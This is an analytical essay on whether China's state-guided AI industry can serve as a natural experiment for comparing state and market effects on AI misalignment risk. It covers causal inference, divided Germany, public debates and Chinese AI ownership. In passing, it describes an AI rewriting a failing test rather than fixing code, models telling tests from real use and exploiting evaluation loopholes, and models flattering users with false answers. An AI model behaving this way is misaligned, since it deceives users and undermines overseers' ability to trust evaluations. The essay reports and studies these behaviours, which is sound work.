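# What China can and cannot show about state versus market AI development and misalignment risk

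## What would make China a natural experiment?

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers work under economic systems that differ in who owns the developers, who allocates their capital and what earns them rewards. In the United States, the owners are mostly private, and money comes from investors and paying customers. In China, the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs) has a larger role in all three. People disagree about whether this makes AI more or less dangerous, and much of the disagreement is about the risk of misalignment.

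An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. A coding system told to make a failing test pass may rewrite the test instead of fixing the program. The same tendency could do serious harm in a far more capable system. Misuse is a separate problem, because an aligned model can still help a criminal by following his instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats malicious use as one category of risk and places loss of control in another, malfunctions.

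Misalignment risk, the chance of serious harm from misalignment, depends on the model and on how its developer tests, releases and controls it. Developers answer to owners and funders, so the economic system around them, including who owns and directs AI development, could plausibly raise or lower the risk. Some critics even treat fear of AI as fear of capitalism.

People who debate state versus market AI development often turn to China because it has dozens of developers with competitive models and a government that set out to steer the field. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), in the years after the 2017 national AI plan, China's leaders saw AI as another field where the state could direct development to catch up with American technology. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Beyond the AI Cold War* describes the popular contrast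 as "U.S. free-market, China state-controlled". It says this contrast captures important differences at the national level, though cities and regions in the two countries often reach similar answers to similar problems.

The American field is small. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) lists three companies that began as model developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and four large technology companies that started developing models later (Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia), and describes the competition at the frontier as largely between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China's field is larger, and its developers have more varied origins. DeepSeek began as a hedge fund's side project, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and others also have their own model families, and the food-delivery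 company Meituan joined them in June 2026.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. The leading American developers mostly keep their models proprietary and sell access to them. China is a major producer of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run or alter the model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It requires a large enough set of the stronger model's answers, but not access to its parameters.

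### Two potential outcomes, one observation

In the statistics of experiments, the treatment is the condition whose effect is in question, here state rather than market direction of AI development. The outcome is what the treatment might change, here misalignment risk or some measurable stand-in for it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, built on the statistician Donald Rubin's work and stressed that a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative. The claim that state direction makes AI safer is therefore incomplete unless it includes what state direction replaces.

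Write Y(state) for the misalignment risk that a country would face if the state directed its AI development, and Y(market) for the risk that the same country would face, over the same years, if the market did. The effect of state direction on that country is the difference:

Y(state) − Y(market)

Nobody can observe both values. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and illustrated it with a fourth-grade pupil who takes a test after a year on a new arithmetic programme. The score the same pupil would have earned after a year on the standard programme does not exist. Holland noted that even flicking a light switch and seeing a room both dark and lit shows the switch's effect only if we assume the room would have stayed dark had nobody touched it. If the light had been going on and off by itself, flicking the switch would tell us little about whether the switch controlled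 it.

A country developing AI is much more like the pupil. China supplies an observation of Y(state), if its system really does amount to state direction, and the United States supplies one of Y(market). China's Y(market) and America's Y(state) are missing. What a direct comparison yields is therefore a sum of two things:

China's Y(state) − America's Y(market)
= [China's Y(state) − China's Y(market)] + [China's Y(market) − America's Y(market)]

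The first bracket is the effect of state direction in China. The second is the gap that would separate the two countries even if both left AI to the market. Suppose, for illustration, that on a scale from 0 to 100 the risk from Chinese AI is 30 and the risk from American AI is 40, so China looks safer by 10 points. If China's risk would have been 25 under market direction, state direction has raised it by 5 points, and China's apparent advantage comes entirely from other differences between the countries. If it would have been 45, state direction has lowered it by 15 points, yet the observed figures would still be 30 and 40.

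Experimenters deal with the second bracket by assigning the treatment at random across many units. The treated and untreated groups then resemble each other on average, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average effect. Two countries are too few for averaging to help, and their systems were not assigned at random.

The second bracket usually contains a confounder, a factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome and so can produce a false link between them. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die, so a careless comparison will make the drug look deadly. The remedy is to compare patients who were equally sick before treatment. But applying the same remedy to a mediator, a factor through which the treatment works, distorts the result. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, comparing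 only patients with equal blood pressure after treatment removes part of the effect the researcher is looking for. Anyone who wants to adjust for a difference between China and the United States therefore needs to know first whether the economic system produced it.

### What counts as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, events outside a researcher's control expose similar groups to different conditions, almost as if at random. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of alcohol pricing in Scotland. The Scottish government set a minimum price for a unit of alcohol in 2018, while England had no such policy. Researchers could compare trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in Scotland, before and after the change, with the trends in England.

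That comparison is persuasive partly because England is a reasonable guide to what would have happened in Scotland without the policy. The records also go back to before either country had it, so readers can check whether the two were already diverging. China and the United States have no such earlier period, because they never built frontier models side by side under the same economic system before one of them switched.

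Researchers disagree about what counts as a natural experiment. Some require an actual lottery run by someone other than the researcher, as when Texas state senators drew slips of paper to learn whether they would serve two years or four. Many more use the term when an outside event has sorted people in a way that seems "as if random". Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, objects to this second usage because it lends these comparisons the authority of a randomised trial, which rests on known probabilities that they lack. On Titiunik's definition, the researcher neither designs nor knows the process that assigns the treatment, and that process depends on an external factor that gave every unit a real chance of either condition. A natural experiment in this sense is still an observational study. Even a process with an element of chance can favour units that would have done well anyway,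 so researchers still have to argue separately that the groups are similar.

Craig and colleagues prefer a broader definition, partly because "as if random" is hard to define, and would count many cases that a stricter definition would exclude. For China, the choice of definition matters less than it seems, because a sound evaluation needs otherwise similar groups under either one.

### The example of divided Germany

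Germany is one of the best candidates in history for a test of economic systems. It split into a communist East and a capitalist West in 1949 and reunified in 1990. Economists have used the division to estimate how communism affects saving, trust, enterprise and political opinion, and they often call it a natural experiment. In *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) used records from before the division to check whether the two populations had started out alike.

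The regions that became East and West Germany already differed before the division. The Allies agreed on the border in London in September 1944, and it followed the old boundaries of German states and Prussian provinces, which had different economies and habits. Where the armies stopped in 1945 did not determine the line, since American and British forces advanced deep into what became the East and then withdrew. Becker and colleagues compared 202 counties in the later East with 652 in the later West. The last column below covers only the 59 counties that touched the later border.

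| Before the division | Later West | Later East | East–West gap at the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working-class share of the labour force, 1925 | 35.6% | 47.4% | +7.3 points |
| Self-employment share, 1925 | 27.3% | 18.9% | −3.9 points |
| Communist vote, December 1924 | 5.0% | 9.9% | +2.1 points |
| Vote for all left-wing parties, December 1924 | 25.4% | 40.6% | +2.8 points |
| Protestant share of the population, 1925 | 49.0% | 91.0% | +9.9 points |
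| Women in the labour force, 1925 | 32.5% | 38.5% | +3.7 points |

Twenty-five years before East Germany was founded, its future territory was more working-class than the future West Germany, with a smaller share of self-employed people and about twice the communist vote share. Comparing only neighbouring areas along the border shrinks the gaps in religion and total left-wing vote until chance could explain them, but the gaps in class and self-employment remain. Region was a confounder because it determined which system people would live under and was also correlated with the attitudes that later studies attributed to the system.

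The years between the war and the founding of the two states made East and West Germany even harder to compare. East Germans paid 1,065 Reichsmarks a head in reparations and West Germans 23. The Soviet Union also dismantled much of the East's industry. By 1948, the industrial capital stock was at 69 percent of its 1936 level in the East and above its 1936 level in the West. Communism and Soviet extraction were therefore a compound treatment, meaning a set of conditions that always occur together, so their separate effects cannot be distinguished. *Geographic Difference-in-Discontinuities* (2021) treats compound treatments as a standing problem for comparisons across borders, along with people's tendency to choose which side to live on.

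Many Germans did choose where to live. About a fifth of the East's population moved west between 1945 and the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961, and those who moved were not typical. Among early movers, 60.8 percent had more than basic schooling, compared with 39.2 percent of local West Germans, and more of them had been self-employed or in white-collar work. If people fled because of communism, their migration is a mediator, and adjusting for it would hide part of communism's effect. Becker and colleagues note in a footnote that such migration could be defined as part of a broader communist "treatment". But some early migrants were fleeing the advancing Soviet army, whatever economic system it might bring, so their migration can't be treated as an effect of communism.

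The migrants also changed West Germany, which was supposed to be the untreated group. After absorbing several million of the East's better-educated residents, it no longer showed what Germany would have been like without communism next door. This is interference, where one case's treatment or behaviour changes the other case's outcome.

Becker and colleagues did not conclude from this that communism had no effects. They reviewed the literature outcome by outcome and asked which way the bias would run. Studies have probably overstated the effect of communism where an earlier difference between East and West pointed the same way as the later one, as with self-employment, and understated it where the earlier difference pointed the other way. The evidence for an effect is stronger for income. Output per head was similar in East and West before the war, but by the end of the 1980s the East's was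 less than half the West's. Reparations and the flight of skilled people make it impossible to calculate exactly how much of the gap communism caused, but a gap that large, from a nearly equal start, is hard to explain without it.

The most convincing results came from comparisons narrower than East against West. Some studies found that East Germans' political views moved towards those of West Germans after 1990. Fuchs-Schündeln and Masella compared East German children born on either side of the cutoff date for starting school, who had spent different lengths of time in East German schools before reunification. An additional year of socialist schooling made a university degree less likely. Differences between East and West cannot explain that result, because all of these children grew up in the East.

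Researchers studying Germany had hundreds of counties, a common language and census records from before the treatment, and the simple comparison still misled them on several outcomes. A comparison of China with the United States is harder to draw conclusions from, because it has only two units and the differences between them are far larger.

### Four conditions for a China–US comparison

To be a natural experiment, China would first need a clear treatment. "State direction" might mean that the government owns the developers, decides where their capital goes, or rewards them for putting national goals ahead of profits. These don't always occur together. A privately owned company, for example, might depend on the state for money. The treatment must also be separable from other differences between China and the country it is compared with, most obviously one-party rule. If Chinese models turned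 out to be safer or more dangerous, the cause might be public direction of investment, which a democracy could adopt, or the political control that accompanies it in China.

Assignment to the two systems would have to be unrelated to risk, which requires more than that neither country acquired its economic system with misalignment in mind. The diplomats who drew the German border in 1944 did not sort counties by their rate of self-employment, but the border followed old provincial boundaries, and self-employment already differed across them. Similarly, the history that gave China its system also influenced its wealth, its number of researchers, when its companies entered the field and its relations with the country that leads it, and any of these could affect risk directly. Craig, Katikireddi and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Experiments*, advise researchers to start from a clear theory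 of how exposure to a treatment comes about. For national economic systems, such a theory would have to cover most of a century. Titiunik's requirement that each unit had some real chance of either condition is even harder to apply, because it is not obvious what probability to assign to the United States having state-directed AI in the 2020s, or how to check it.

A natural experiment also requires that neither case influence the other. For China, the observable Y(state) is the risk under state direction while the United States develops AI through the market, though the notation leaves out that second condition. The risk might be different if every leading developer answered to a state, but no such world has existed. If a Chinese developer distils an American model, the new model may also take on habits that arose under market incentives, so similar behaviour in both countries would be poor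 evidence that economic systems make no difference. The two countries also influence each other through competition. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as reinforcing each other's advantages and risks through their AI ambitions.

The last condition is that the outcome be measured the same way in both countries. Serious harm from misalignment is so far mostly a forecast, so researchers have to use stand-ins such as a model's behaviour in tests or its developer's precautions. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If models from one country did this more than models from the other, the same test would understate their risks more. Access to models also differs. Anyone can run an open-weight model and probe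 it at length, while outsiders usually reach a proprietary one through a service its developer controls.

Comparisons of East and West Germany had a similar problem. Becker and colleagues warn that output figures for the communist East need careful handling, because a planned economy has no market prices to calculate them from and because officials may have misreported. The economic system had affected both output and its measurement. The same could happen with AI wherever a government or an investor can influence what a developer publishes about its own tests.

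## Who argues from the Chinese case, and what do they conclude?

The dispute over capitalism and AI risk began as an argument about Silicon Valley, and China came into it later as a counterexample. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) discussed Elon Musk's scenario of a strawberry-picking AI that keeps improving itself until it destroys civilisation and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang suggested that technologists find this plausible because they already know startups, which try to grow exponentially and wipe out their competitors. The imagined AI never considers whether its actions are a good idea, and companies rarely do either. Chiang argued that the people who run companies could consider this, but that capitalism pushes them to let the market decide what counts as good.

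The blog post *Ted Chiang* quotes a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein in which Chiang made the broader claim that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He asked Klein to imagine a world run on Denmark's principles, with universal health care, childcare for everyone and perhaps a basic income. He said people there would worry much less about a new technology, because most of what people fear now is that companies will use it to cut costs by laying them off.

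Chiang did not offer state direction as the alternative to American capitalism. Denmark has private companies and open markets alongside a large welfare state, and the 2017 essay asks companies to rethink how they practise capitalism without abandoning it. Evidence that Chinese AI is dangerous would therefore do little to show whether Chiang is right. Losing a job to a machine is also a different problem from misalignment, since an AI that does exactly what a cost-cutting employer wants is aligned with that employer. Butterick similarly argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI that works as intended could still weaken liberal democracy by concentrating capital.

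The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in 2018 in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He agreed that companies resemble the AI in Musk's scenario, because both are optimisation processes, which push relentlessly towards one goal and ignore the other things people value. But he denied that the resemblance could show whether fears of AI are mistaken. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he argued, and nobody concludes that the future will contain no fusion power. He also thought Chiang had the history wrong, since the worry came from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the technology billionaires took it up later.

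Alexander's examples of optimisation include evolution and electoral politics as well as capitalism, and some of his readers extended the comparison to other political and economic systems. One suggested that the real superintelligent AI might be a one-party dictatorship building a digital totalitarian state. Another wrote that every economic system has perverse incentives, and that systems that use state force more freely almost certainly have worse ones. A reader more sympathetic to Chiang argued that companies that put money first are the most likely to build a runaway AI, so making society less ruthlessly capitalist would be one way to reduce the danger. Chiang had mostly described what people fear, whereas this reader made a claim about what makes AI dangerous, which evidence from other economic systems could in principle support or undermine.

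### "Capitalism versus humanity"

The journalist Garrison Lovely made the causal claim at length in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), a cover story for the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*. Unlike Chiang, Lovely took the risk of extinction seriously. He cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine-learning researchers put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 10 percent or more. He argued that companies keep building anyway because success would be worth so much. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do the full range of human intellectual work, would give employers a worker who needs no wages and can't join a union. A model powerful enough to threaten humanity would also probably be the most valuable thing in existence, which would make it very hard to switch off. Lovely summed up the conflict between trillion-dollar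 companies and civil-society groups as "capitalism versus humanity".

When Lovely announced the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk, one commenter objected to that phrase. The commenter agreed that the rush to advance AI makes safety harder and that market competition contributes to it, but doubted that another economic system would do much better. The Soviet Union was not capitalist, yet it developed nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its output on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany did. It also did not seem to handle dangerous technology more safely, judging by the accidents at Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl.

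The commenter then turned to China, where the state largely sets the AI industry's priorities and directs or provides part of its investment. The commenter acknowledged that China has markets too, but argued that its national AI plan and its industrial policy, Made in China 2025, had much more to do with security, control, strategic competition and growth than with free-market competition. The commenter saw no reason to think the Chinese state would want AI any less without markets.

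Another commenter thought capitalism probably does speed up AI progress, because progress depends on accumulating computers and private owners collect the returns on the computers they buy. A central planner could spend 20 percent of national output on computers, but the officials involved might have little reason to, because they would gain no more from it than anyone else. This could be an argument for capitalism or for restraining it, depending on whether fast progress is good. The first commenter accepted that capitalism is probably faster, but thought the difference was too small for economic systems to be a useful way of analysing extinction risk.

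Lovely conceded part of the objection. The philosopher David Chalmers had told him in an interview that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build AGI, and the article had described the existing world and said little about how another system would behave. Still, Lovely found it interesting that the leading developers were all corporations. A firm can greatly increase its profits by replacing workers with machines. AGI might bring a government the growth and military power it wants, but might also damage stability and popular support. Lovely therefore expected firms to pursue AGI more aggressively than governments.

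Lovely added an argument about externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. If the risk of extinction is an externality, he wrote, governments are more likely to bear the cost of reducing it, while firms are more likely to pass it on to everyone else. He had also come across claims that China's leaders were less interested in AGI than in narrower tools, such as facial recognition, that would help them stay in power, but he said he had not yet looked into these claims in depth.

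The argument about externalities works better within a country than between countries. A government that makes a factory clean up its smoke is protecting its own population. If a country lost control of a very capable AI, people everywhere could suffer, but most of the military and economic gains from building it first would go to that country. Its government would have much the same incentive to neglect risks to the rest of the world as a firm has to neglect risks to the public. Whether states are more careful than firms may depend on whether they are racing one another.

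### Blaming competition

Other forum writers think the underlying problem is competition, of which capitalism is only one form. On this view, a developer that spends time on alignment falls behind one that doesn't, whoever owns them. One of these writers, replying to an essay that said capitalism would lead to extinction through AI, argued that communist states would fail in the same way, and that even a communist world government would, because its researchers and officials would still compete for funding and prestige. The essayist largely agreed, saying that rivalry between nations or ideologies would have the same result, but that capitalism produces it fastest.

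Readers objected to that conclusion too. One pointed out that nobody wants an AI they can't control, so competition also rewards developers for making their systems controllable. Another thought the competitors had mistaken a suicide race for an arms race, and might slow down if they understood the danger, even if they remained rivals. The disagreement matters for China because, if rivalry produces the risk under any economic system, China and the United States could have similar levels of risk for as long as they compete. Comparing them would then reveal little about either system.

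Some people who doubt that capitalism is to blame still think some systems would do better than others. One forum writer guessed that the Soviet and Chinese systems would do no better than the American one, but that a world more like Europe would be handling AI with "significantly more dignity". The writer attributed this partly to luck and partly to good reasoning about how to govern a society. The guess is close to Chiang's thought about Denmark. Both involve a comparison between kinds of market economy, and China's record can't provide evidence about that comparison.

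### The case that Chinese AI is more dangerous

The security researchers Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023, thought AI accidents were more likely in China, citing the government's lax approach to technological hazards and its poor record of managing crises. The forum discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (the initials stand for the Chinese Communist Party and the US government) includes several further arguments. One is that censorship and state control of the media would make the world less likely to hear about reckless decisions or early warning signs, as happened with information about the origins of COVID. Another is that the party faces much less outside pressure than American developers and the US government, which voters, courts, journalists and non-profit organisations can all challenge if they are careless.

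A contributor to the same discussion asked whether Chinese developers had published detailed plans for handling more dangerous models, and whether any of their staff had resigned in protest over safety, as some had at OpenAI. The contributor thought people should first ask whether a country's developers were likely to produce an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. People tend to skip that question and ask which country's leaders would make better use of one.

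Some replies were sceptical. One said that leading developers publish little wherever they are, so the two countries are equally opaque. Another cited a 2024 report by Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China, as evidence that Chinese experts do discuss the subject, including the risk of extinction, though less prominently than Americans. A reply that favoured China predicted that the country would share the wealth from AGI more equally, because most of the gains from American productivity growth over the past 50 years had gone to the very rich. But this is a separate question from misalignment, since a country could distribute the proceeds of AI fairly and still lose control of it.

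The forum writer Erich Grunewald also expects superintelligence developed in the United States to be safer. He adds that he prefers American values and that the resulting AI would probably reflect them. He contrasts Anthropic's Claude with xAI's Grok to illustrate how values could enter a model. Both companies are American, so the difference he cites arose within a single economic system.

One participant in the discussion of Chinese and American AGI questioned whether anyone faces a choice between the two. A more realistic choice, though still a simplified one, would be between China getting AGI 6 to 12 months after the United States and getting it 3 to 6 months after. The effect of a shorter American lead is separate from the effect of an economic system. It depends on how both countries respond to the gap, and widening the lead could make AI safer even if the two systems were equally dangerous.

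### Credit for leaner models

Chiang's remark about fear and capitalism reappears in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an August 2026 essay by Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier, published on Schneier on Security. They consider it a technological problem when an AI mixes up facts or falls for a simple trick. But when an AI assistant saves a doctor time, they argue, market incentives determine whether the doctor spends longer with each patient or the managers give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors.

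Sanders and Schneier classify flattery by AI models as a technological problem. Major models give people the answers they want to hear, even when those answers are false or bad for them, and Sanders and Schneier blame developers for choosing to train models that please users. This is the closest their essay comes to discussing misalignment. If developers make that choice because flattered customers come back, flattery is also a capitalism problem, and an example of how a market could produce behaviour that users would reject on reflection.

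In their essay, Sanders and Schneier cite China as evidence that AI could be developed differently. The leading American companies spend enormous sums pushing the frontier forward. Chinese developers, they write, work in a "different political and economic system" and are making smaller, more efficient models and giving them away. The essay also mentions American efforts to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and describes China as betting on models that developers can train on older chips and people can run on their own computers. It therefore contains two possible explanations for the leaner models, China's political and economic system and its shortage of advanced chips.

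Their other example is Apertus, a model that Swiss research funders, universities and supercomputing centres developed together. They trained it on existing public computers, using renewable hydropower and only data licensed for use with AI. Their incentive was to produce a public good instead of a private profit. Switzerland is a democracy with a market economy, so Apertus shows that a government can pay for AI without running the rest of the economy or restricting political opposition.

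### Four inferences from the Chinese case

People have drawn four main conclusions about economic systems from these arguments. Proponents leave some of the premises below unstated, but their conclusions depend on them.

| Conclusion | Premises | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalism is not the cause of the danger, because China races too | The state directs Chinese AI; China pushes AI about as hard as the United States does; it would do so without a capitalist rival | The United States as it is, and the United States under state direction |
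| State direction lowers misalignment risk | Governments weigh more goals than firms do; they are likelier to pay to prevent harm to others; the Chinese state makes developers act accordingly | Chinese developers as they are, and the same developers left to the market |
| State direction raises misalignment risk | Chinese AI faces less outside scrutiny; less scrutiny makes accidents likelier; state direction causes the lack of scrutiny | State direction with one-party rule, and state direction without it |
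| A different economic system yields different AI | Chinese models are leaner and more open; the economic system explains this | Developers under the two systems with equal access to chips |

Capitalism could still cause racing even if China races too, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though some people who have never smoked get it. A state could race for security while companies elsewhere race for profit. If China does race, that refutes the claim that *only* capitalism makes countries rush, and suggests that ending capitalism might not stop them. The commenter who answered Lovely made this point by saying the pressure was not unique to capitalism, and one good counterexample is enough to establish it. But the commenter also doubted that things would be much better under another system, which is a claim about the size of an effect and depends on America's unobserved Y(state).

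For China to be a counterexample, it must also be racing for its own reasons. If its leaders are pushing AI because American companies are, then American capitalism is one cause of the Chinese effort, and the Chinese case can't show that capitalism isn't driving the race. Even if both countries were racing equally, their economic systems could affect misalignment risk in other ways. For example, two countries could develop AI at the same speed while one required much more testing before release.

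The conclusion that state direction lowers risk rests on Lovely's reasoning about governments in general, and he did not offer China as proof. Anyone using China as proof would have to show what Chinese developers would do without the state. Low risk in China today would not show this, since a weaker model can do less harm whoever owns it. Better evidence would be that developers under close state control take more precautions than similar Chinese developers with more freedom.

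Those precautions would also have to address misalignment. One contributor to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* suspected that much of China's safety research is about reducing factual errors and keeping models from making politically incorrect statements. A government worried about stability might well fund that work first. One forum writer who expects a Chinese lead to make alignment harder still acknowledges that central control could help. If the state put all its developers under one authority, they might stop racing one another and have more time for safety, though the race with other countries would continue.

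The Chinese case is hard to use as evidence that state direction raises risk, because China combines state direction with one-party rule, and censorship and weak courts are features of one-party rule. Separating the two would require cases of each without the other, and Apertus is only a small start. The scarcity of safety researchers in China may also have another cause, since the West leads in AI research generally and produced most early work on misalignment. These distinctions matter little to an official who only wants to know whether AI from China is more dangerous, whatever the reason. Drexel and Kelley's claim addresses that question, and it could be true even if China's economic system had nothing to do with the danger.

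The claim that a different system yields different AI is the most modest of the four, and the furthest from misalignment. To credit the system with leaner models, we would need to know what Chinese developers would build with all the chips they wanted, or what American developers would build with as few as Chinese developers have. The argument would also need a premise connecting lean, open models to misalignment risk. Sanders and Schneier don't supply one, because they are mainly concerned with cost, energy and who benefits. Openness could lower the risk, because outsiders can examine an open-weight model more thoroughly, or raise it, because anyone can strip out the model's safeguards.

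These arguments also depend on China's system differing enough from capitalism to serve as a contrast. Venkatesh (2025), in *Capitalism and the Very Long Term*, defines capitalism as a structure in which private owners, or people acting for them, make most decisions about production under market incentives. By that definition, a country's plans and slogans matter less than who owns its AI developers and who decides what they build. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, so it is an awkward example of an alternative to capitalism.

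## Is Chinese AI run by the state and American AI by the market?

Most of China's leading AI developers are private companies. The party-state owns little of the best-known ones, but it regulates them, subsidises their computing and buys their products. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, classify this influence by whether the state acts as investor, regulator or customer. They argue that officials steer private developers mostly through minority stakes and financial incentives, and much less by command. Their evidence comes from company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents, and they accept that public documents can't reveal every channel of influence.

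### Small stakes with special rights

Between 2017 and 2019, China's Ministry of Science and Technology named 15 companies "AI National Champions" and gave each a field to lead, such as autonomous vehicles for Baidu and medical imaging for Tencent. Cheng and Lim put average state ownership of these companies at 6.17 percent in December 2024. The typical stake was lower, since ten of the 15, including Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, had no state equity. The surveillance-camera maker Hikvision was 41.6 percent state-owned, and without it the average falls to 3.6 percent. The list is also a poor guide to today's start-ups, because it includes facial-recognition companies such as SenseTime and Megvii but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai).

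A minority stake can give the state more say in a company's strategy than its size suggests, without giving it control. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, agreed to buy 15 percent of the speech-recognition company iFlytek and still held about 12 percent in 2021. Under the agreement, iFlytek set up a committee, including at least one director nominated by China Mobile, to advise its board on long-term plans, major investments and research priorities. In return, China Mobile promised not to increase its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders.

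A special management share, or "golden share", often amounts to just 1 percent of a company, but it lets its state-affiliated holder veto critical decisions, such as investments and executive appointments. The Communist Party first proposed these shares in 2013 for state-owned media companies. A fund under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has since bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba.

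A veto lets officials stop a plan but not write one. Cheng and Lim think much of the veto's effect comes before officials use it, because managers adjust their plans to what they believe officials expect. This is plausible but hard to test, since a company that anticipates officials' wishes looks just like one that wanted the same thing anyway.

DeepSeek's fundraising shows how a small state stake can carry unusual rights. Liang Wenfeng started the company in 2023 as the AI arm of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and it took no outside money until a June 2026 round that raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026), a Chinese-language account of American reporting, says Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The central government's National AI Industry Investment Fund contributed 1 billion yuan,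 at most 2 percent of the round, but it invested in DeepSeek directly, with voting rights and no ban on selling. All other outside investors had to pay into a partnership that Liang manages, accept a five-year ban on selling and go without a vote. Liang still kept absolute control, so the fund could not overrule him.

More state money arrived in the next round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, published in October 2026, described the investors as both leading Chinese technology investors and powerful state-backed institutions. In November, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported from company records that the investors' partnership holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. It said affiliates of Tencent and funds backed by CATL each supplied about 9.6 percent of the round, and China Mobile about 7.7 percent.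 If their shares in the partnership match their contributions, China Mobile acquired about 1.3 percent of DeepSeek and Tencent about 1.7 percent.

Zhipu has a similar mix of owners. Two Tsinghua University professors founded it in 2019, and its backers include Alibaba and Tencent, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Challenger Zhipu Said to Weigh Shifting IPO to Hong Kong* (2025) noted. Zhipu raised more than HK$4.3 billion ($558 million) when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that Beijing's state-owned capital was among the 11 cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before a listing. Yet five months later, *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026), on the investor website Caproasia, named founder Tang Jie and chairman Liu Debing as the key controlling shareholders.

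State-founded laboratories, such as the prominent Shanghai AI Laboratory, are closer to the popular picture of Chinese AI, but private companies can be involved in them too. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes Zhejiang Lab, which the Zhejiang provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba jointly founded in 2017.

### Who supplies the money and the computers

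Government guidance funds are state-backed funds that buy stakes in companies in favoured industries. China began building up government venture capital in 2005, and officials created an average of 238 funds a year between 2013 and 2018, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The 2017 AI plan redirected this system towards AI, including in inland regions that private investors had neglected. The national fund that invested in DeepSeek started with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). Provinces that want a share of national capital usually have to commit their own money.

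State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the committed capital in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, takes these figures from the Chinese data provider Zerone. They cover the whole private-equity market, so they don't measure who pays for AI. Committed capital is money that investors have promised, and some of it passes through privately managed funds. Chen also describes Western venture capital and Chinese private wealth as retreating, which would raise the state's share even if the state invested no more.

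The 90 percent figure is especially misleading for the leading developers. Liang put 20 times as much into DeepSeek's first outside round as the national AI fund did, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are large enough to fund models from their other businesses. A start-up without a rich founder has fewer sources of funding, so the state may have the most financial influence over small companies, which are the least likely to build a frontier model.

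The state reaches many more companies through cheap computing than through board seats. Local governments issue vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting computers to train a model. American Affairs puts a standard voucher at $140,000 to $200,000, though Hangzhou has offered as much as $1.1 million. The central government has also planned eight national computing hubs, which let a company in Shanghai train its models on machines in Inner Mongolia, where land and power are cheaper.

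Subsidies also let officials favour particular kinds of AI. Beijing refunds 40 percent of computing costs on Chinese-made hardware and 30 percent on foreign hardware. Hangzhou pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for products for manufacturing and heavy industry. The open-source payment gives some support to Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier's claim that China's political and economic system produces more open models. But 1 million yuan is a trivial sum to DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, and 陈 reports that Liang firmly believes in open-source AI.

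The state can guarantee demand as a customer. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes procurement mandates and informal guidance that push state-linked data centres away from the American chip designer Nvidia and towards Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. Under its AI Plus plan of August 2025, the government aims to integrate AI into 70 percent of six key areas by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, which should create more customers for Chinese developers.

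Some researchers also believe that government contracts give Chinese companies an advantage in data, because a company that runs a city's cameras can train on the footage. Cheng and Lim dispute this, because they found that contracts and regulations tightly restrict what companies may do with government data, and that companies often use public, synthetic or proprietary data instead. If Cheng and Lim are right, procurement affects what developers sell more than how they train their models.

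### The party and the regulator

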